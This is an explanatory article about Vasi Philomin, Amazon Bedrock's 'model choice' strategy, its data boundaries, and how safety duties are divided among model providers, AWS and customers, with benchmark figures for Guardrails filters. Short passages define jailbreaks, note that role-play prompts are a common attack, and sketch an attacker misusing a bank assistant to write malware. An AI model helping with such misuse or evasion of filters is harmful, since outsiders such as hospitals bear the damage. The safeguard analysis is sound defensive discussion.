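# Vasi Philomin on model choice and Amazon's enterprise approach to AI safety

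## Vasi Philomin and how Amazon Bedrock works

Vasi Philomin is a computer scientist who was vice president of generative AI at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, until June 2025. He helped create Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies use AI models from many developers. In interviews he argued that companies need a choice of models because no single model suits every use. AWS markets this idea as "model choice". It also affects AI safety, because each firm involved controls only some of the risks. When a company uses a model through Bedrock, another firm has usually trained the model, AWS runs it, and the company decides what its own product will do.

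Philomin studied at the University of Maryland in the 1990s and spent a summer at Daimler-Benz in Germany working on software that detects traffic signs and pedestrians, he told GeekWire in November 2023. He then worked at Philips for more than a decade, where his projects included street lighting that cities could control remotely. Bensinger reported for Reuters in June 2025 that Philomin had spent eight years at Amazon and overseen Titan, a family of models that Amazon trained itself. CRN's *AWS Loses Generative AI GM And Amazon Bedrock Leader* (2025), drawing on his LinkedIn profile, lists more than a dozen other AWS services that he launched or managed, including the programming assistant CodeWhisperer. On 1 July 2025 he became head of data and AI at the German industrial group Siemens, a newly created position (Siemens, 2025).

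### Who does what on Bedrock

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data. Developers can build many different applications on it. Amazon gave search, content creation and drug discovery as examples when it made Bedrock generally available in September 2023. The prompt is the text given to the model, and the output is what the model returns. Some models can also take in or produce images, sound or video.

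The model provider is the company that trained the model, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, or Meta, which makes Llama. The customer is the company that builds an application on the model, and the end users are the people who use that application. If an insurer builds an assistant on Claude to answer policyholders' questions, Anthropic is the model provider, the insurer is the customer and the policyholders are the end users. AWS runs the model, and the policyholders may never learn that AWS or Anthropic were involved. Amazon is sometimes both host and model provider, because it also offers its own models on Bedrock, first Titan and then, from December 2024, Nova.

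The difference between customer and end user matters because the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* make the customer responsible for what its end users type as well as for its own prompts.

### One request, step by step

A policyholder types a question about water damage into the insurer's application. The application turns the question into a prompt, usually adding material from the insurer, such as instructions about tone or the relevant passages from the policy. Looking up passages and adding them to the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model use documents that were not in its training data.

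The application then sends the prompt to Bedrock through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The request also includes a model ID, a short string of text that identifies one model, and proof that the request comes from the insurer's AWS account. AWS's *Supported foundation models in Amazon Bedrock* lists an ID for each model. If the account's settings permit that model, Bedrock passes the prompt to a copy of the model on AWS's systems. The model generates an output, which returns to the application for the policyholder to read. If the insurer has set up Guardrails, Bedrock's configurable filters, they check both the prompt and the output.

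The insurer manages no servers for any of this and pays AWS for what it uses. Charges for certain models appear on a bill from AWS Marketplace, AWS's online store for other companies' products. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs*, this is because the model providers sell those models.

To try a Meta model instead of the Claude model, the insurer changes the model ID in the request. Its AWS account and security arrangements stay the same, but the next prompt goes to a model trained by a different company, with different data and different ideas about what a model should refuse to do.

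AWS's *Model choice* promises that customers can swap models "without rewriting code", but the phrase in AWS's FAQs, "minimal code changes", is more accurate. AWS's *Model availability & compatibility* lists five request formats, and support for them varies by model. If both models accept the format that the insurer's application already uses, an engineer may need to change only one line. Otherwise, someone has to rewrite the request.

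Testing a new model takes longer than the edit that switches to it. A prompt that works well with one model can work badly with another, and the new model may not follow an instruction to avoid a subject even if the old one did. AWS supplies evaluation tools that let a customer compare several models' outputs for accuracy, harmfulness or fit with the company's style. For the results to be useful, the customer has to run the tools on prompts that resemble its real traffic.

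### The AWS boundary

If the insurer bought access to Claude directly from Anthropic, its prompts would go to Anthropic. On Bedrock they normally do not, because of where the model runs.

AWS keeps a separate account, called a model deployment account, for each model provider in every Region (a group of AWS data centers in one part of the world) where Bedrock operates. When a provider delivers a model, AWS copies the provider's software for running and training it into that account. The Bedrock team owns and operates the account, and the provider has no access to it, so the provider cannot read the logs, prompts or outputs. An expert on re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer forum, quoted this explanation from AWS's documentation in a 2026 discussion headed *Amazon Bedrock*. A customer who wanted to analyze anonymized research data with Claude Sonnet 5 from Ireland had asked whether Anthropic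 would receive the data. The expert replied that it would not, and that a European setting would keep the processing within AWS's European Regions. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* gives a shorter version of the same explanation and adds that calls to a model stay on the AWS network.

Customers' prompts and outputs stay within the AWS boundary, the set of systems under AWS's control, unless a setting allows otherwise. A prompt that stays within the boundary can still be stored there. In the re:Post article on sharing, AWS states that Bedrock does not store inputs and outputs at all. AWS's *Data retention*, from June 2026, instead describes a data retention mode, a setting that determines whether Bedrock stores prompts and outputs and whether AWS or the model provider may review them. In "default" mode, each model's own policy applies, so AWS may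 keep data for some models to detect abuse, but the provider does not receive it. In "none" mode, AWS writes nothing to durable storage, and Bedrock blocks requests to any model that requires retention.

Another mode lets AWS pass data to the provider, and two Anthropic models from 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, normally work only in that mode. AWS still states in its FAQs that no model provider receives customers' inputs or outputs. That is true of most models on the service, but customers can't rely on it for these two.

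All of this is AWS's own description of its systems, and an ordinary customer cannot inspect a model deployment account to check it. AWS cites outside audits of its security controls, including the SOC reports that many companies require of their suppliers, and these give the description some independent support.

Model providers cannot see the prompts that customers send through Bedrock, which is a good reason for an insurer with medical and financial details in its files to use it. The drawback for safety is that providers cannot watch for misuse of their own models. AWS has to do this instead, and may use automated systems to look for breaches of its own terms and the provider's.

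### From six providers to nineteen

Amazon announced Bedrock in April 2023 and made it generally available that September, with models from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Stability AI and Amazon itself. The company promised to add Meta's Llama 2 within weeks, and when Philomin spoke to GeekWire in November, he could list Meta as a sixth provider. Most of the providers were known for models that produce text, while Stability AI was known for images.

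AWS's current list, *Models at a glance*, still includes those six and now has thirteen others: DeepSeek, Google, Luma AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Moonshot AI, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Qwen, TwelveLabs, Writer, xAI and Z.AI.

Some providers on the list offer only some of their models. OpenAI's entry includes GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, but Google's includes only Gemma, a family whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, and not its flagship Gemini models. Availability also varies by Region. AWS offers more than 100 other models, many of them specialized, through Bedrock Marketplace, and customers can import models they have adapted themselves. The "hundreds" of models in AWS's marketing therefore differ considerably in what they do and who is responsible for them.

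### Philomin's public record

Philomin's statements about Bedrock come from interviews and briefings in 2023 and 2024, when he was an executive selling the product. The GeekWire piece, published the week before AWS's annual conference, re:Invent, presents highlights from an episode of the podcast Shift AI. AWS sponsored another podcast interview, TWIML AI's *AI-Powered Peer Programming with Vasi Philomin*. He also appeared on Eye on AI (2023), hosted by the journalist Craig Smith. TechRadar's *Does generative AI replace people?* draws on a group briefing he gave at re:Invent in 2024. These are good sources for how AWS presented Bedrock to potential customers, but they contain no tests of whether a choice of models made applications safer.

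When Philomin talked about safety, he meant companies using AI responsibly. He told GeekWire that Amazon had a framework covering fairness, explainability, robustness and governance, that people should keep checking what AI produces, and that organizations should be open about their AI systems so that individuals could decide whether to use them. He presented privacy as a product feature, saying a company could customize a model with its own data and keep that data secure. In the TechRadar briefing, he described guardrails as a way for a company to set policy for all its applications, such as whether they may discuss competitors or mention politics. An insurer would care about these issues, which concern how one company's product behaves, and the company can set most of the rules itself.

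Philomin said in the same briefing that regulation was "absolutely needed", but that separate rules in every country with nothing in common would stifle innovation. He said AWS was working with regulators toward some agreement. He thought time and research would solve the remaining challenges of responsible AI, and he strongly believed that generative AI does not replace people. Six months later, as Bensinger reported, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy told staff in a memo that the company would need fewer people in some existing jobs and expected its corporate workforce to shrink. Jassy also expected to need more people in other kinds of work, so his memo did not directly contradict Philomin, though it was much less reassuring about jobs.

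Neither GeekWire's highlights nor TechRadar's article includes any remark from Philomin on catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of advanced AI or using it to build weapons capable of mass killing. Both pieces were about products and the workplace, so the absence is weak evidence of his views on it.

His move to Siemens has added little to the record so far. In the company's announcement, he called the physical world, meaning machines, factories and infrastructure, the "next great frontier" for AI, but he did not mention model choice. His new job includes leading the development of a foundation model for industry. Such a specialized model would fit his earlier view that different models suit different uses, though he did not make the connection himself.

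## The argument that no single model is enough, and the contrast with Microsoft and OpenAI

AWS uses the phrase "model choice" for three separate claims: that no model is best at everything, that no company should depend on a single model, and that one platform should host all the models a company uses. A company might agree that different models suit different jobs and still buy each one directly from its developer. Another might think one model is best at everything and still want a second in case the first fails.

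Philomin was clearest about the differences between models. He told GeekWire in 2023 that when Amazon asked customers what they found difficult about generative AI, one theme was that no model fits every use. Another was that some uses cost much more than they are worth, so companies need a cheap enough way to apply AI at scale. He came closest to arguing for a platform a year later, in the briefing that TechRadar attended. He said that a model alone doesn't help a company build applications, because the company also needs "workflows that work across the models".

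Philomin's interviews state Amazon's sales argument well, but he did not originate it, and most of it was already company policy. When Amazon announced Bedrock in April 2023, Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of AWS, said that one model was unlikely to serve all customers "or even all the needs of one customer", as Bove reported in *Amazon is taking on Google and Microsoft with its own generative A.I* (2023). Jassy added that good models take billions of dollars and many years to train, which most companies would rather avoid. Matt Wood, an AWS vice president, told Albergotti in *Amazon's vision* (2023) that there didn't seem to be "one model to rule them all". Selipsky used the same phrase in 2024, according to eNCA's *Race for AI isn't zero-sum, says Amazon cloud boss*. Ruba Borno, who manages AWS's relations with partner companies, was still using it in October 2026, when she spoke to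 Haranas for *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (2026).

### Whether different models suit different uses

Swami Sivasubramanian, who ran databases and machine learning at AWS, gave more specific reasons in ITPro's *AWS distances itself from Google, Microsoft with 'unique' approach to generative AI*. He said text models differ in their tone of voice and in how well they handle languages other than English, because their developers trained them on different data. At its 2023 London conference, AWS showed a marketing firm using four models for one campaign. Claude wrote the product description, Stable Diffusion made the image, AI21's Jurassic-1 wrote the social media posts and Titan supplied search terms. The image needed a different kind of model, but the writing tasks are weaker evidence because one good text model could have done them all, and ITPro's account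 doesn't compare how well each model did.

Better evidence comes from *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of executives at 100 very large companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). OpenAI led in general chatbots and customer support, Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, and Google's Gemini was strong in most uses except coding. These results show what companies use, which is only a rough guide to which model is best. Wang and colleagues think OpenAI leads in chatbots partly because it arrived early.

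Speed also matters. An AWS executive told Fortune (2025) that some applications can wait for a more accurate answer while others need a fast one, and gave Amazon's own Nova models as an example of fast models. That would be a reason to use a second model even if one model gave the best answer to every question.

AWS also expected many developers to succeed. "We thought there'd be a lot of models," said Matt Garman, Selipsky's successor, in Axios' *Amazon's "any model you want" strategy*. There are, but most of the use has gone to a few. Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) found in *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that corporate spending was consolidating around a few closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. Wang and colleagues describe an "emerging oligopoly". In April 2026, Garman told Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, that a handful of models do the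 vast majority of the work.

Two or three good models are enough to give a customer a real choice, so this concentration doesn't defeat the argument. But it does mean that offering the leading few models matters more than offering the hundreds AWS advertises, and until 2026 AWS didn't offer OpenAI's most capable models.

### What a cheaper model saves

Suppose one model really did lead on every task. Cost could still justify using a second.

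In an invented example, the insurer's assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a month, and 900,000 of them are easy, such as questions about opening hours. A strong model costs $0.02 per request, so using it for everything costs $20,000. A small model costs $0.001 per request. If the insurer sends it the easy requests, they cost $900 and the 100,000 hard ones cost $2,000, for a total of $2,900. The monthly saving is the number of requests, times the share that are easy, times the difference in price:

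1,000,000 × 0.9 × ($0.02 − $0.001) = $17,100

Using two models saves money overall only if the saving exceeds the cost of comparing and maintaining them. Someone has to build the step that separates easy requests from hard ones, test both models, and repeat the tests when either changes. At 10,000 requests a month, the saving would be $171, which would not cover much of an engineer's time.

The cost of correcting mistakes can also cancel out the saving. If the small model gives one extra wrong answer per 1,000 easy requests, that adds 900 wrong answers a month. Correcting them at $19 each would use up the whole $17,100 saving. The $19 estimate is probably too low for an assistant that might wrongly tell people their insurance covers them.

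The insurer can make this saving with models from a single developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, for example, has three models at different prices. According to Amazon (2026), Sol is for advanced reasoning, Terra is for everyday work at half the cost of the earlier GPT-5.5, and Luna is for large numbers of simple tasks. Cost is therefore a better argument for using several models than for using several developers.

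Companies differ in how much they care about the price of AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber said it had spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, and that fear of runaway bills was making companies reconsider where they used the most powerful models. A few months earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Stratechery that far more customers were asking for extra capacity at any price than were arguing about the price. He was surprised by how much of the demand was for the most capable models. Altman sells those models, but the a16z survey partly supports him. It found that 75% of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its most advanced models at the time. In the same Stratechery interview, Garman said he expected customers to move toward a mix of large and small models over time.

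### Depending on one model

An application that relies on one model has nowhere else to send a request when that model fails. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, examined records from more than a thousand customers for its *State of AI Engineering*. In March 2026, 2% of calls to language models returned an error, and almost a third of those errors occurred because the customer had reached a usage limit.

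Models also go out of service. GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests Datadog examined for that month, although OpenAI had already retired it from ChatGPT. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for a time in 2026. In 2024, companies told a16z that they used several models partly to avoid lock-in to one supplier and partly to adopt new advances quickly.

Most large companies now use several models. *2024* (2024), a report by Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm and an investor in Anthropic, drew on a survey of 600 US decision-makers and found that companies typically used three or more. OpenAI's share of the corporate market had fallen from 50% to 34% in a year, while Anthropic's had doubled from 12% to 24%. The most common reasons companies gave for changing models were security and safety (46%) and price (44%). By mid-2025, OpenAI's share was down to 25% and Anthropic led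 the market, according to a Menlo press release carried by BigDATAwire (2025).

In a newer Andreessen Horowitz survey, Wang and colleagues found that 81% of companies were testing or using three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. OpenAI was ahead again, with 78% of companies using its models in live products, against 44% for Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in OpenAI, so the leader in each firm's survey was a company that firm had invested in. This may be due to the samples rather than bias, because Menlo's 2025 survey included startups and Andreessen Horowitz's covered only large companies.

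Datadog's records show actual use instead of survey answers, and more than 70% of its customers used three or more models. But this figure counts models, not vendors, so it includes any company that uses three OpenAI models and still depends on OpenAI. All these figures show that companies find several models worth having, but not that the resulting applications work better or are safer.

Extra models can make safety harder to manage. Datadog warns that companies tend to add new models faster than they remove old ones. Spreading calls across several services also makes it hard to apply safety rules consistently. The insurer has to test the refusals and mistakes of every model it adds.

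Philomin accepted that having a choice of models created work for customers. In SiliconANGLE's *New Amazon Bedrock offerings provide a new way to fast-track generative AI* (2024), he said that they needed to find out which model did best for their own use before choosing one or more. AWS said that its evaluation tools cut the time this took from weeks to hours. A year earlier, Sivasubramanian had acknowledged to ITPro that businesses lacked concrete ways to compare models for a particular use, and said they would learn from experience.

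### Whether one platform should host them all

The case for a single platform is mostly about convenience. A company already on AWS can keep its existing security controls and count its spending on models toward its AWS spending commitment. Amazon says it charges the same for the GPT-5.6 models as OpenAI does. Stratechery argues that many companies care most about getting models through the cloud they already use, and that this helped Anthropic when Microsoft was the only large cloud company selling OpenAI's models.

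Companies can use several models without Bedrock. About 80% of those Wang and colleagues surveyed were comfortable getting models directly from the developers, up from about 40% in March 2024, though this doesn't mean they preferred buying direct. Some companies use a gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many developers' models. Garman acknowledged that some AWS customers were already calling OpenAI's models from outside AWS. Putting every model on one platform also creates a dependence on it, since a serious failure at AWS could cut off all of them at once.

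An obvious objection is that the argument suited Amazon, which had no leading model and so had good reason to tell customers that no single model mattered very much. ChatGPT's success had made generative AI look like a race between Microsoft and Google, and Amazon's Titan models drew little attention.

Garman told Axios that the approach was deliberate and not a result of being late. He said everyone else had launched chatbots while AWS had "stepped back" to ask what businesses would want to build on. Philomin similarly told TechRadar that another chatbot would have been the easiest thing to make. Both said AWS was responding to what customers wanted, but many customers wanted OpenAI's models, which AWS couldn't sell them then. When the models arrived on AWS, Garman said customers had requested them "for a really long time", according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft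 Cedes Exclusivity* (2026).

The surveys support a good part of the argument, and Amazon's motives don't make it wrong. Those motives are a reason to be more careful with the claim about platforms, where Amazon has the most to gain and the evidence is weakest.

### How Microsoft and OpenAI differed

Microsoft put OpenAI's models at the center of its AI strategy and used GPT-4 throughout its Copilot assistants. It was also the only large cloud company that could sell OpenAI's leading models, which it did through its cloud service, Azure. OpenAI offered only its own models, through Azure and directly to customers. Bloomberg reported that for the first three years of the AI boom, cloud customers who wanted the latest from OpenAI went to Microsoft.

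Axios reported in October 2024 that Garman considered this risky for Microsoft, because it was betting on models from a company it also named as a competitor. The bet went very well financially. Microsoft (2025) valued its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion.

Amazon was making similar investments. By December 2024 it had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2024), and was launching its own Nova models. In February 2026 it agreed to a partnership with OpenAI worth up to $50 billion, as The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* reported. Amazon first presented Bedrock as a "neutral platform", but it now has large investments in two of the developers whose models it sells, and it competes with both.

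The contrast had narrowed by 2024, when Microsoft and Google were also offering other developers' models on their clouds, including Meta's Llama. OpenAI's first models on Bedrock arrived on 5 August 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now provides simplified access to OpenAI open weight models* (2025). Anyone could download the weights of these models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, so Microsoft's exclusive rights did not keep them off other clouds. Microsoft and Google also added them within days, AWSInsider's *AWS Jumps on OpenAI's gpt-oss Open-Weight AI Model Bandwagon* (2025) reported.

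### OpenAI's leading models reach Bedrock

Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights on 27 April 2026 (Microsoft and OpenAI, 2026). Under the previous agreement, from October 2025, the exclusivity would have lasted until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that broadly matches or exceeds human abilities.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
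|---|---|---|
| Sale of OpenAI's models through an API | Only on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | On any cloud |
| New OpenAI products | No stated right for Azure to have them first | First on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive until AGI, and continuing through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
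| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. According to Stratechery, the change came because exclusivity had begun to hurt Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Exclusivity brought customers to Azure but kept OpenAI away from companies that would not leave AWS, and Anthropic was growing quickly.

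The day after the announcement, AWS began a limited preview of OpenAI's latest models, its programming agent Codex and a service for building agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, using other software. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 followed in June, and the GPT-5.6 family became generally available on 9 July. GPT-6 Astra arrived on 8 September. Amazon says that customers can use it without sharing their data with OpenAI.

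### What still separates them

Microsoft still gets OpenAI's products first, receives part of OpenAI's revenue and owns a large share of the company. Microsoft also sells far more finished software to office workers than AWS, which mainly sells the parts that other companies build with. Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft 365 Copilot was the leading chat product among large companies and GitHub Copilot the leading programming assistant. AWS has not given up on models of its own, as Herrera reported in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (2026). Bedrock still lacks Gemini, so it cannot give customers every leading model.

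Agents may make models harder to swap. Bedrock Managed Agents, AWS's service for building them, uses OpenAI's harness. A harness is the software around a model that handles its tools, memory and permissions. Altman told Stratechery that he no longer thinks of the harness and the model as entirely separable. He also said OpenAI was offering the service only with Amazon. Asked whether AWS would do the same for other developers' models, Garman replied that "the fullness of time is a long time". About seven months later, on 2 December, AWS announced Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock in Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026).

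Customers can therefore choose between OpenAI and Anthropic when they start building an agent. Switching later is likely to be harder than changing the model ID in a request, because the agent's tools and memory may also depend on the harness. AWS also sells AgentCore, a set of components that work with any model, but customers who use it have to assemble more of the system themselves.

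## How safety is divided between model provider, AWS and customer

AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* explains that each model provider trains its models to decline certain requests, and that these refusals vary between model families and even between versions within a family. Each provider also has its own policy on what customers may use its models for. A company's own rules, however, stay the same whichever model it uses. If a bank decides that its assistant must not give investment advice, it needs one set of controls that applies to both Claude and Llama.

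Philomin offered Guardrails as that set of controls. In July 2024 AWS released it as a separate API so that companies could use the filters with models running outside Bedrock. He told VentureBeat that the filters would work with any sort of model and that "it could even be OpenAI's models", which Bedrock did not sell at the time. He presented this as a further step in model choice. It also fits his remark to TechRadar later that year that a model alone doesn't help a company build applications. Filters are one of the things the company has to add. *Bedrock Guardrails*, part of Mozilla.ai's software documentation, also describes the filters as independent of any model and able to check inputs or outputs.

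Models that share a set of filters can still differ, because Guardrails can block an answer that a model would give but can't make a model answer a question that its provider trained it to refuse.

### What each party does

In his interviews, Philomin mostly described the customer's part: comparing models, setting filters and having people judge the results. AWS's policies and documentation describe the rest.

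The model provider trains and tests the model and sets the rules for its use. Some providers restrict use for surveillance, biometric identification or predictive policing, and a customer can sometimes ask for an exception. The provider knows the model best but normally can't see what Bedrock customers do with it. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement for the UK government's summit that year, says the company might share anonymized totals from its abuse filters with providers. These totals could show a provider such as Anthropic that a kind of misuse was increasing, but not who was responsible.

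AWS secures the service and looks for abuse. If its automated checks find a possible breach of the rules, AWS may ask the customer to explain how it uses the service, and may suspend the customer's access. AWS may also block images that appear to show child sexual abuse and report them to the authorities. In 2023 Amazon said that Bedrock stored no inputs or outputs and that no person reviewed them as part of its filtering. By October 2026 there were exceptions. If AWS's classifiers flag traffic for any OpenAI model except four with open weights, AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days so that software can check it for abuse. Anthropic's strongest models have stricter rules.

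When AWS's Trust & Safety team reports suspected abuse, AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* asks the customer to acknowledge the report within 24 hours, investigate, fix the problem and tell AWS what it found. The abuse report identifies only a small sample of prompts, so the customer has to look for a wider pattern. Bedrock's logging is off by default, so a customer that never turned it on may have few records to search.

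For its own models, AWS is also the provider. Amazon said in 2023 that it tested Titan with its own staff and outside specialists who tried to make the models misbehave. It concluded that Titan added no risk beyond what a malicious person could already pose using only the internet.

Titan's image generator also puts an invisible watermark in every image by default. Sherry Marcus, then director of Amazon Bedrock Science, said in TechTarget's *AWS boosts Amazon Bedrock GenAI platform, upgrades Titan LLM* that the watermark was meant to prevent disinformation. Anyone using Amazon's detection API can check whether Titan made an image. The watermark can't identify images from other companies' generators, so an image without one may still be fake.

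The customer chooses the model and sets the filters. The Responsible AI Policy (AWS, 2025) also makes customers and their end users responsible for all decisions, advice and actions based on AWS's AI services. Customers that use these services for consequential decisions, including lending and financial advice, must assess the risks, test the system and arrange suitable human oversight.

Philomin made his advice on human checking more specific in *Announcing new tools and capabilities to enable responsible AI innovation*, a 2023 AWS post he wrote with Peter Hallinan, who leads work on responsible AI at AWS. According to the post, a customer's own staff or workers supplied by AWS can judge outputs in Bedrock's evaluation tools. This helps a bank choose a model, but the bank itself has to arrange checks on the answers that account holders receive after launch.

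### How Guardrails works

The 2023 post uses an online bank as an example, and the same bank can show how the filters fit together.

The bank's staff first describe denied topics, such as advice on which shares to buy, in ordinary language. Guardrails then blocks questions and answers on those topics. Next, staff set thresholds for hate speech, insults, sexual language and violence. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* shows a content filter that scores text from 0 to 1 in each category and lets the customer decide what score counts as a violation. If the bank sets the threshold for insults at 0.3, the filter blocks an angry complaint that scores 0.4. If the bank sets it at 0.7, the filter allows that complaint and some more insulting messages.

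Guardrails can also remove personal data, such as names or account numbers, from prompts and outputs. The last check, which AWS calls contextual grounding, compares an answer with the source documents before the end user sees it. If the bank's rate sheet gives 3.5% for a savings account and the model writes 4.5%, this check should catch the error, but it won't help if the rate sheet is out of date.

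### What AWS's figures leave out

AWS said in April 2024 that Guardrails blocked "up to 85%" of harmful content, as SiliconANGLE reported. AWS's *Responsible AI* now gives the figure as "up to 88%". In July 2024, AWS said the grounding check caught more than 75% of hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up.

"Up to" means that 88% is the best result. The figure doesn't show how much lower the other results were, which languages and kinds of harm they covered, or how much harmless text the filter blocks. False blocks matter because a filter that blocked every message would stop 100% of harmful content. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) reports that one product, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules, but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the same style.

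AWS gives more detail in AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. In its own tests across 14 common languages, the newer version of the filter had a recall of over 78%, meaning that it caught that share of harmful content, and a balanced accuracy of over 88%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two numbers: the share of harmful content caught and the share of harmless content allowed through. Taking the figures as exactly 78% and 88%, the share of harmless content allowed through is:

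2 × 88% − 78% = 98%

The filter therefore blocks about 2% of harmless messages. The two 88% figures may match by coincidence, but if AWS's "up to 88%" is this balanced accuracy, the filter blocked closer to 78% of harmful content in the same test.

Even 2% matters when most messages are harmless. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter catches 780 of those and misses 220. It also blocks about 20,000 harmless messages, or roughly 25 for every harmful one it stops.

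Independent tests of Guardrails are scarce. Waibl and colleagues warn that companies selling filters often run the tests, and their own comparison of 33 systems doesn't include Bedrock. The most useful independent test is *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers are mostly at universities, but one of their affiliations is Virtue AI, an AI security company. They used more than 150 real safety policies to generate harmful examples, paired these with harmless ones on the same subjects, and ran 19 filters on them. In finance, which included fraud and money laundering, Bedrock caught 53.0% of the harmful examples and the best filter caught 86.0%.

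Several other tests come from Amazon's competitors. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) comes from Enkrypt AI, which sells its own filters. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a filter misses harmful text or blocks harmless text. Bedrock did well on harmful prompts but very badly on one collection of harmless ones. This may be because many prompts in that collection ask the model to play a role, which is also a common way to attack a model. Fiddler AI (2025) tested how well products check answers against source documents, and its own product came first with a score of 0.84.

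| Test | Measure | Bedrock | Microsoft's Azure Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, finance | Harmful examples caught | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| Kang and colleagues, cybersecurity | Harmful examples caught | 79.7% | 1.8% |
| Kuamr and colleagues, harmful prompts (SAGE) | F1 | 0.922 | 0.010 |
| Kuamr and colleagues, harmless prompts (Awesome ChatGPT Prompts) | F1 | 0.112 | 0.995 |
| Fiddler AI, answers against sources | F1 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

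Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also ranked their own company's product first, ahead of Bedrock, Azure and Lakera, in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*. The ranking may be fair, but vendors choose the examples in their own tests.

The consultancy Wavestone left every product on its default settings in its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*. That treats the products equally, but it doesn't measure what a bank could achieve by adding its own denied topics. The bank will learn more by testing Guardrails on messages like those its account holders send.

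### Four failures at a bank

If the bank's assistant insults an account holder who has complained about a fee, the bank is mainly responsible. The provider should have trained the model not to do this, but the bank chose the model, set the threshold for insults, and could have tested the model on angry messages.

The bank is even more clearly responsible if the assistant gives a made-up interest rate. Neither AWS nor the provider knows what the bank pays on its savings accounts. The bank can supply the correct rate, turn on the grounding check and have staff review answers about money. In February 2024, Air Canada lost a case over a similar mistake, TechTarget reported. Its chatbot had offered a customer a bereavement discount that the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal found that the airline had negligently misrepresented the discount.

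Any of the three parties could be responsible for a leak of personal data. The bank is responsible if its application retrieves the wrong person's file and puts it in the prompt, AWS if the data escapes from its systems, and the model provider if the model reproduces personal details from its training data. The bank is probably the most likely source, because its application handles account records all day. Removing all personal data from answers isn't a complete solution, because account holders will sometimes ask for their own details.

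In the fourth case, someone uses the bank's assistant to write malicious software and attacks a hospital with it. On paper, this is also the bank's failure, because AWS's terms make the bank responsible for what its end users type and what the model generates, and AWS's policy forbids customers from letting others use the service to harm people.

In practice, the bank is poorly placed to prevent it. Its staff know about loans and fraud but may not recognize malicious code. A stricter filter would cost the bank money and annoy its account holders, while most of the benefit would go to the hospital, which has no contract with the bank, AWS or the provider. The provider knows whether its model can write such software, but it can't see the conversation. AWS can look for similar requests across many customers, but it knows less than they do about what each application is for.

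The attacker could also open an AWS account and use Bedrock directly. As the customer, the attacker would have no reason to turn on Guardrails, which would leave only the provider's training and AWS's abuse detection as safeguards.

### Whether the division leaves gaps

Critics can object that when three companies share responsibility, each can assume another has dealt with a risk. The provider may expect customers to add filters, while a small customer may think the model is safe enough without them. AWS offers the model and the filters but leaves the customer to decide how to use them.

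The reply is that the customer knows its own use best. AWS points out that built-in safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need. Police analysts have to read threats, and health workers have to process notes about people in crisis. A single strict filter would interfere with this work, but a loose one would be unsuitable for a bank.

This reply works well for the first three failures, because the bank has the relevant knowledge and loses money or customers when something goes wrong. It works badly for the attack on the hospital, where the bank knows less and has much less to lose. Protecting outsiders requires some controls that the customer can't turn off, and those have to come from the provider or AWS.

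### Microsoft's filters and monitoring

Microsoft filters more by default than AWS does. When a company uses an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft checks prompts and outputs for harmful content in real time, while on Bedrock the customer has to set up Guardrails. But Azure Content Safety did poorly in tests by Kang and Kuamr, so a filter that is on by default may not catch much.

Microsoft also used to keep more data. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Simon (2025) quoted a September 2024 version of the company's privacy page. According to that version, Microsoft stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Microsoft had removed that sentence by February 2025. According to its change log, it had added information about review by AI in November 2024.

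In the version from October 2025, software checks for signs of repeated abuse and may then select a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs. AI models review the sample by default, and authorized Microsoft employees review it if necessary. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to opt out of the storage and human review, although Microsoft warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately. Automated review can continue for these customers.

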